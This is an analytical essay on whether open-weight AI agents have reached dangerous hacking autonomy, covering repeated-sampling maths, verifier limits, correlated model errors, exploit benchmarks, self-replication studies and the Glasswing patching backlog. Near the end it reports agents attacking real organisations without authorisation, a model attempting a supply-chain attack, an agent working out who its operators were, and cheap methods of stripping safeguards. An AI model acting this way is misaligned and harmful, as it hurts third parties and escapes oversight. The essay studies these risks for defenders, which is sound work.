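The research on this began with much weaker models. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, up to 250 tries at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one try and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-try system at the time, which combined two closed models, fixed 43 per cent.

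With five tries, DeepSeek beat individual closed models, fixing 29.6 per cent of the bugs for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent for $51, and GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39. For every model, the project's own tests showed which fixes worked, and a real user might not have such tests.

Two years later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compared using a fixed budget for one long run with using it for ten short ones. It tested six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and counted the ten short runs as a success if any one of them succeeded.

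| Test | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Splitting the budget helped much more with questions than with tasks that take an agent many steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs did better than one long run only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less than older ones, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten short runs. Extra copies therefore seem to help weaker models most, though six models are too few to be sure.

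The comparison holds the total number of tokens fixed, so it understates what cheap models can do on the same budget. Ten full-length runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost less than one with Opus.

### Recognising success

Many attempts are of little use to someone who can't tell which one worked. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems without an automatic checker. With 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one answer was right for 98.4 per cent of the problems. But when they used a majority vote or a scoring model to choose the final answer, the best method got only 41.4 per cent of the problems right, barely more than with 100 attempts.

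*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, published later in 2024, identified false positives as the main difficulty, because unit tests and AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the resulting limit. If a is the chance that a try is right and the checker accepts it, and s is the chance that the checker accepts a try, whether right or wrong, then N tries produce a correct final answer with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>). As N grows, this probability approaches a/s but can't exceed it.

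Alarms have a similar effect. If each failed attack has some chance of alerting a defender who then closes the way in, the same fraction gives the chance of ever succeeding, with the chance of an alarm replacing the chance of a false positive. The table shows the highest chance of success that the two agents from the 32-step example can reach with unlimited tries, assuming the checker always accepts a real success.

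| Chance that a failed run passes as a success, or ends the attack | Weaker agent (3.4% a run) | Stronger agent (52% a run) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 99% |
| 5% | 42% | 96% |
| 10% | 26% | 92% |

At 5 per cent, the weaker agent can never match even one run by the stronger agent, however cheap its runs are.

Hacking suits repeated attempts unusually well because some successes are obvious, such as getting into a locked account, though success in finding flaws is less obvious. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models can make up for their lower intelligence by checking far more code, like "a thousand adequate detectives" who together outdo a single brilliant one. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a security system that works with many models, so it would benefit if this were true. AISLE showed eight small or cheap models a function containing a flaw that Claude Mythos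 Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted it.

After a reader's challenge, AISLE also tested the repaired version of the function. Six models examined each version three times. They found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If they raised false alarms at the same rate on other code, a search of 1,000 functions, only one of them flawed, would produce about 667 alarms, and a person or a better model would have to work out which one was real.

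The test also skipped the search for the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the cheap models got detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. Fort acknowledges that AISLE had isolated the relevant code and that the test doesn't show that open models can find and exploit the flaw unaided.

Using more AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Weaker models' failures are easier to spot, which is a small advantage. On a set of programming problems, the standard tests passed 1.5 per cent of the incorrect solutions by Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o.

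### The price of a failed try

A failed run on the institute's undefended networks had no consequence beyond the tokens it used. On a real network, each of 22 attempts would give the owner another chance to notice. Some systems also respond to failure automatically, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords. RAND recommends testing agents against active defenders as well.

Failures can also harm the agent's own user. At the invented error rates in the previous section, somebody who ran the weaker agent 22 times with full access to their files would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one bad deletion, compared with 0.1 per cent for one run of the frontier agent. Running each agent in a sandbox with its own copy of the files would avoid this, but incautious users tend not to do so.

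### Shared blind spots

The formula also assumes that a failure on one try doesn't make failure on the next more likely. In practice, average success rates hide large differences between tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the mathematics problems in Iyengar's analysis on 27 per cent of tries, on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96 per cent of them. Ten tries actually solved 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

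Brown and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. If DeepSeek had a 15.9 per cent chance of fixing each bug on every try, five tries would have fixed 58 per cent of the bugs, about twice the share it actually fixed. A user who multiplies an agent's average success rate by the number of tries will therefore usually overestimate what repeated tries will achieve.

Using several different models seems an obvious remedy, but they tend to fail on the same things.

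- On MATH, the set of problems used above, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar calculates that mixing the two models would have added 5 percentage points if they had failed independently. It added 1.6.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer.
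- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These correlations may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Mixing models works better in hacking, where an agent can often check whether an attack worked. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) took the better result from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on each of ten hacking scenarios. Their combined results matched Claude Opus 4.7's, although V4 Pro alone was weaker than GLM 5.1. One pass through all ten scenarios cost $3.57 with V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus.

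This is probably the strongest evidence that cheap models can match frontier ones, since a pair of open-weight models matched a then-new closed model. But it covers only ten scenarios, and the pair used twice as many tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller model released alongside V4 Pro, did not complete an attack in any scenario. Many personal agents run small models like it, so the typical careless user's agents are further from Opus's level than Lebovic's pair was.

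### A step beyond the model

If a model has no chance of completing one of the steps, p is zero, and so is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> for every k. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems even after 10,000 tries. Gemma-2B, a very small model that had seen more code in training, solved 0.02 per cent of them with one try and 7.1 per cent with 10,000.

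People disagree about how often this happens in hacking. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) compares hacking to cryptocurrency mining, in which whoever does the most computation tends to win. It notes that models kept making progress on the UK institute's simulated network as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens. On this view, a defender has to use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them. The essay puts the price of each Mythos attempt at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. The institute's Opus runs cost about 85 cents per million, so the essay's estimate probably counts text the model was only rereading at full price.

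The programmer antirez rejects the comparison between repeated runs of a model and cryptocurrency mining. He argues that a miner is certain to find an answer eventually, but repeated runs of a model explore the same few lines of thought and then stop finding anything new, so the model's intelligence sets the limit. His example is a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which exists only because several individually harmless mistakes interact. He reports that weak models guess at the separate mistakes without understanding why they are dangerous together.

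Fort and antirez report different results for open-weight models on the OpenBSD flaw. In Fort's results, GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw in one attempt when AISLE showed it the right function, while Qwen3 32B classified the same code as safe. antirez says he tried GPT-OSS-120b too and that it doesn't really understand the flaw. Neither test settles whether many cheap agents can do the work of one frontier agent, because recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system and writing a working attack.

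Later tests suggest that each side is right about different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at results from 71 short hacking challenges, where all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On the 32-step network, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before its limit, probably because it lacked some necessary ability.

Testers can't easily tell a very small chance of success from none. An agent with a 3.4 per cent chance of finishing a run has a 71 per cent chance of failing ten runs in a row, so an agent that fails all ten test runs might still succeed at least once if a hundred people tried it.

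### Teams of agents

Agents that divide up the work or share what they learn don't fit the formula, because their attempts aren't independent. Sharing can help a lot. It helped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but those agents ran on frontier models.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents on equal computing budgets, across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at the same time, the best kind of team raised the average score from a single agent's 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The worst kind, in which the agents never communicated, scored 17.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for a single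 agent.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because coordination used up tokens that the agents needed for the work. Mistakes spread most in teams where nobody checked the results, so a careless owner who starts a group of agents without a supervisor is likely to get the least reliable arrangement.

A real attack involves both kinds of work. Many cheap agents can scan thousands of systems for a known weakness at once, but following a single 32-step chain through a network is closer to the Minecraft task. So many open-weight agents are a better substitute for a frontier agent in broad, shallow attacks than in deep ones.

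### One careless user and a million of them

Somebody who wants an agent to book a holiday or tidy a hard drive gains little from running many copies of it. They would have to pay for every run, compare the results and prevent duplicate bookings. They are more likely to pay for one better model. The option of running many agents therefore does little to weaken the lag argument for an individual incautious user.

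A population of careless users is different because its members make many attempts without meaning to. Suppose 100,000 people each leave an agent to do ten tasks a day, and each task has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a serious break-in at somebody else's company. Each person would cause a break-in about once every 27,000 years on average, but the group would cause three or four a year, with a 97 per cent chance of at least one in any given year.

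Nobody in this population has to recognise a success or pay for all the attempts. The failed attempts are also spread over thousands of victims, none of whom sees enough of them to notice a pattern.

Ordinary safety tests are too small to detect such rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates their risk by measuring how likely each request is to produce bad behaviour, rather than only whether it does, and extrapolating from the riskiest requests. When 900 requests were used to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological answers were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. That margin is wide, but a test that simply found no failures in 900 requests would give no estimate.

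The lag still helps at this scale. If weaker models made each break-in 15 times less likely, roughly the difference between the two agents in the 32-step example, the chance of at least one in a year would fall from 97 to 22 per cent. But running 15 times as many agents would cancel the benefit, and people have more reason to run extra agents when models are cheap. In OpenRouter's late-2026 figures for OpenClaw, open-weight models handled at least 30 times as many tokens as closed American ones. If the number of tasks were proportional to tokens, open-weight agents would cause about twice as many break-ins as closed ones, even with a success rate 15 times lower. For Hermes Agent, where the token ratio was about 10 to 1, they would cause about two-thirds as many. These are rough illustrations, because OpenRouter's figures miss many closed-model users and cheap agents may use more tokens per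 task.

Shared blind spots make accidents more likely to happen together, which is worse even though the average number stays the same. If thousands of owners run the same model, one malicious web page that hijacks it could affect many of them on the same day.

Running more agents doesn't help if a task includes a step that no open-weight model can perform. But if a model has even a small chance of completing the whole task, a large number of agents may soon produce a first success. Kimi K3 completed the institute's 32-step attack in one of ten runs. At that rate, a thousand users who each tried once against the same target would succeed about a hundred times.

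## Have open-weight models reached dangerous levels of autonomy?

Open-weight models have reached dangerous levels of autonomy in hacking. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out around the end of August 2026, builds working attacks on browser software about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged in April to be too capable for general release. Open-weight agents are still much worse than the best closed ones at long attacks on whole networks, and there is less evidence on whether they can pay their own costs or keep copies of themselves running. But it is no longer safe to assume that the models available to reckless users are too weak to do grave harm.

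### Four abilities and their thresholds

An agent can be dangerous in one way and harmless in another, so it helps to test each ability separately. Developers and governments set different thresholds, and those below are rough working ones. The last column lists what a careless owner may give the agent before it has shown any skill.

| Ability | Rough danger threshold | What an incautious user may already supply |
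|---|---|---|
| Sustaining long tasks | Finishing work that would take a skilled person a day or more, without help | Unlimited running time |
| Breaking into systems | Building a working attack on widely used software, or taking over a company network | Passwords and access to an employer's network |
| Acquiring money and computing power | Covering its own running costs | A bank card and a cloud account |
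| Copying itself and persisting | Keeping a working copy on a machine its owner doesn't control | A server and permission to install software |

An agent would probably need all four abilities to become impossible to switch off. But it needs only the first two to do serious damage to strangers, and its owner's passwords can make up for a lack of hacking skill. An open-weight agent could therefore be dangerous well before it can survive by itself.

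### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of software flaws, as one of the main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete one.

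Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, but outside evidence suggests the advance was real. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May, though part of that rise could come from people searching harder. The Decoder reported results from ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Chrome. With occasional human hints, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running any command on the target system, on 21 of the flaws. GPT-5.5 reached that level on two, and none of the other models tested reached it.

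Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and considered it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. That puts the release at about August 28, between four and five months after Mythos Preview.

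Anthropic tested both models in sandboxes and published the results on September 29. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the scores.

| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Full takeover of a program's execution, 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

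These differences are too small to rank the two models. If two equally skilled models each made 410 independent attempts at these success rates, their totals would differ by about eight successes on average through luck alone, and here the difference was six. The second test is more useful for comparing with older models. GLM-5.2, released only in June, scored zero on it, as did Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

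Both tests in the table probably understate what a patient user could get from these models. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 worked on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is close to the threshold for breaking in, although an expert chose the target and gave some guidance.

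Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulations, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. These weaknesses mostly help criminals, since careless users rarely trigger a refusal.

### How far to trust the comparison

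Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, has accused several Chinese developers of copying Claude, and would gain customers if governments restricted open-weight models. It also chose and ran the tests. Independent confirmation would be most valuable for its finding about safeguards, because that finding most directly favors its own product.

The finding about hacking ability has better support. The US government's CAISI published its assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic published its own. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's description of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That description compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't by itself show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack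 code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. This is also evidence that the model was dangerous, since a company that competes with Anthropic had strong reason to dispute that. It is weaker evidence than a government test, however, because developers like to advertise strong models and a short safety review can also serve as publicity.

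Some people think open-weight models crossed the threshold earlier. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so criminals gain more from agents that can help at every stage than from one that excels at building exploits. With a model at the level of GLM-5.2, one person could manage several hacking agents as they broke into networks, stayed there and extended their access. If Saxe is right, ExploitBench measures the wrong thing, and open-weight models were dangerous by June.

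The main evidence that open-weight models are not yet dangerously autonomous is that nothing terrible seems to have happened. *GLM-5.3*, an October 2026 article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, reports Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 model's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because a month is a short time and attacks by a privately run model are hard to attribute. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign by monitoring its own service, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

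### Where open-weight hackers still fail

Only a month before GLM-5.3's weights came out, the best open-weight model had looked much less threatening. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's highest level, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 got partway through many of the tasks and scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

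Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both leading open-weight models, but their results differ widely, probably because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for hacking. An owner who picks an open-weight model for its general ability may therefore get one that is poor at hacking. The comparison also slightly favours the closed models, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 attempted every attack even with its safeguards on.

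On the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's earlier tests. Mythos Preview averaged 22. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to over 40 per cent. The two best public closed models succeeded in six and seven runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself "when directed to do so and given initial network access".

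An incautious user doesn't normally direct an agent to attack anyone, but may well give it initial network access by running it on a work computer with their own login.

GLM-5.3 has the same weakness on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trails the leaders. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, so its average success rate was at most 23 per cent, even if it succeeded on every attempt at those three. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59 per cent for OpenAI's model on CyScenarioBench, which also tests complete attacks, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios may differ, so the comparison is rough.

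Extra time also helped GLM-5.3 less than it helped the frontier model Claude Mythos 5. In a timed test by Z.ai, which Baptista and Chen describe, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3's total fell from 58 per cent of Mythos 5's after two hours to 53 per cent after six.

### Sustaining long tasks

AISI measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that frontier models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the estimated doubling time was eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the February trend.

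The doubling time lets us convert the lag into a difference in ability. If open-weight models follow the same curve 4 to 7 months behind, frontier models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. When a frontier agent could reliably do tasks that take an expert ten hours, an open-weight agent could reliably do tasks that take 3.5 to 5.5 hours. That difference is meaningful, but either agent could do a lot of damage if left unsupervised for an afternoon.

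Outside hacking, the best open-weight models sometimes show no lag. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can improve four language models through further training, using seven benchmarks to test the results. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 30.7. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus is negligible, and developers may have prepared for the test because it is public. Even so, an open-weight agent matched the best closed models of early summer on a long technical task with little human help.

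### Money and computing power

The evidence on earning money is older and comes from simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the final bank balance. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's paper on an earlier model in the series, reports a balance of $4,432, the highest for an open-weight model in February and close to Claude Opus 4.5's.

Those earnings wouldn't keep an agent running for long. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour to rent 32 chips for its Kimi K3 test, and at that price a year's earnings would run Kimi K3 for 69 hours. A model the size of GLM-5.3 could run on eight of those chips for less than 12 days. Newer models presumably earn more, but an agent that made its money honestly would have to run a shop much more profitably to cover the cost of renting its chips.

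An agent that can break into other people's computers can use those machines instead of earning money to rent its own, so the thresholds for hacking and for acquiring computing power are closely linked. An agent might also spend its owner's money. If the owner gives it a cloud account with no spending limit, it can acquire computing power without any test of its ability.

### Copying itself and persisting

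Self-copying is the one ability where an open-weight agent has an advantage over a closed one. An agent running on Claude or GPT can copy its software to another computer, but the provider can still cut off the copy's access to the model. To become independent, the agent would have to steal the model's weights from a well-guarded laboratory. GLM-5.3's weights, by contrast, are on a public website. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, they would take about 50 minutes to download over a gigabit connection, and Muse Glimmer's would take just over two minutes.

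Open-weight models could already perform basic self-replication in 2024. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, told two agents to replicate themselves on a computer that already held their weights. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials, and one running Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90 per cent. However, copying files and starting a program on a prepared machine falls far short of surviving outside a test environment.

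AISI's RepliBench (2025) breaks autonomous replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights out of a company, and staying on a machine for a long time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model AISI tested, could do many of the parts but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Today's best open-weight models are far ahead of it, so the result is only a minimum for what they can do now.

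To persist, an agent also needs some awareness of who is in charge. In April 2026, AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox designed to reveal little about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

Model size limits how far the most dangerous copies could spread. A model that can build browser exploits needs several data-centre chips, and the owner of those chips would probably notice it running. Muse Glimmer could run unnoticed on millions of gaming computers, but it is much less capable. Small models are improving too, so this protection will last about as long as the local lag.

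### The frontier since Mythos Preview

By the time an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, closed models had advanced further. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows a reviewed security design and, unlike the 32-step network, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which gives these results.

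| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models' hacking ability "Critical", a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

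Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer couldn't get the same result from the public version. But someone running an equally capable open-weight model would face no provider's safeguards, so the test conditions are a better guide to that case than to the model's current public use.

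AI agents sometimes attack without being asked to, which makes their abilities matter more. During a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people install. In separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

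No open-weight model is known to have broken into Zero Energy, and today's very probably couldn't, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. As a rough extrapolation, adding the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured for hacking to GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November 2026 would put an open-weight equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. GPT-6 Astra could already break in, though more slowly, and AISI had published tests of it by September 28. Counting from that date, the range would be late January to late April 2027. On home computers, where the lag seems to be a year or more, the same ability would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest.

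These dates are not a forecast, because AISI warned in July that its lag figures don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match later jumps, and going from no successes to 23 out of 23 is a very large jump. The one comparable case is mildly discouraging. Mythos Preview was also an unusual jump, and GLM-5.3 matched its exploit-building within five months. But open-weight models have taken longer to match long attacks than short ones, which suggests the later dates are more likely.

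The extrapolation also assumes that open-weight developers want to catch up in hacking and will release the weights of the models that do. Z.ai trained for hacking and released the weights after a two-week delay, but Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. If every leading open-weight developer followed Moonshot, the lag in hacking could grow even while the lag in general ability shrank, though a single developer following Z.ai would be enough to end the hacking lag.

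## Is a few months' head start long enough to prepare?

In 2026, a head start of almost five months gave defenders time to find many software flaws but not to fix most of them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that built browser attacks about as often as Mythos Preview did. A few days later, Anthropic had counted 421 patched flaws in open-source software, out of more than 26,000 possible flaws its models had found. Preparing for careless use of agents also requires changes to software standards, insurance and law, and comparable changes took from seven months to more than four years.

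### How the buffer works

The idea of an adaptation buffer starts from the expectation that dangerous abilities will spread as they get cheaper to reproduce. Toner says an ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines nuclear weapons that required less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective, so she would rather use the time before an ability spreads to make society more resilient.

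For cybersecurity, she suggests measures such as training critical infrastructure operators, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not a security specialist.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a head start exists. In its model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power and how efficiently that spending turns into performance. As efficiency rises over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, even as older abilities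 spread.

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a dangerous ability cost $100 million at first and got cheaper at the same pace, it would cost about $7 million after two years and $500,000 after four. Open-weight releases spread the ability much sooner, because only one developer has to pay for the training and everyone else gets it for the price of running the model. The buffer ends when the first developer willing to publish its weights catches up, which can be years before hobbyists could afford to train such a model.

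Preparation succeeds if it takes less time than the buffer lasts. In the notation used earlier, open-weight models cross the danger threshold at T + L. If defenders learn what is coming at date F, they have T + L − F to prepare. When the first clear sign of a dangerous ability is a closed model that already has it, F equals T and the buffer is the lag, L. An earlier forecast gives defenders more time without slowing AI development. For example, if the frontier crosses the threshold in January 2027 and the lag is six months, a convincing forecast in July 2026 would give defenders 12 months instead of six.

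The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around August 28. The buffer therefore lasted about 143 days for the ability to build attacks on browsers.

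Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in one month. Outsiders can't tell how many of these the partners have fixed. KIberblick, a German technology site, points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without reporting the fixes to any public list.

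The partners' experiences seem to have varied. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft as struggling to keep up, and reports that dozens of its engineers and managers met in mid-May while the company raced to fix its code.

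The record is much better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and those below cover all severity levels.

| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
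| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or 12 per cent. They had patched 421 by early September, so they were fixing about 26 a week. At that rate, the other 4,458 reports would take more than three years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more. Anthropic skipped outside review for 3,225 of its reports, so some of those may be wrong.

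*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than two months earlier. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of progress. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may help explain its tone, but even by Anthropic's figures most of the reported flaws remain open.

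Many of those flaws probably matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw.

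VulnCheck has also traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. That is mildly reassuring about published flaws, but it gives little idea of how dangerous the thousands of unpublished ones would be if an attacker found them independently.

A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, about a tenth of the buffer, but a maintainer who received 20 such reports and handled them one at a time would need 40 weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Most projects have few people to share the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

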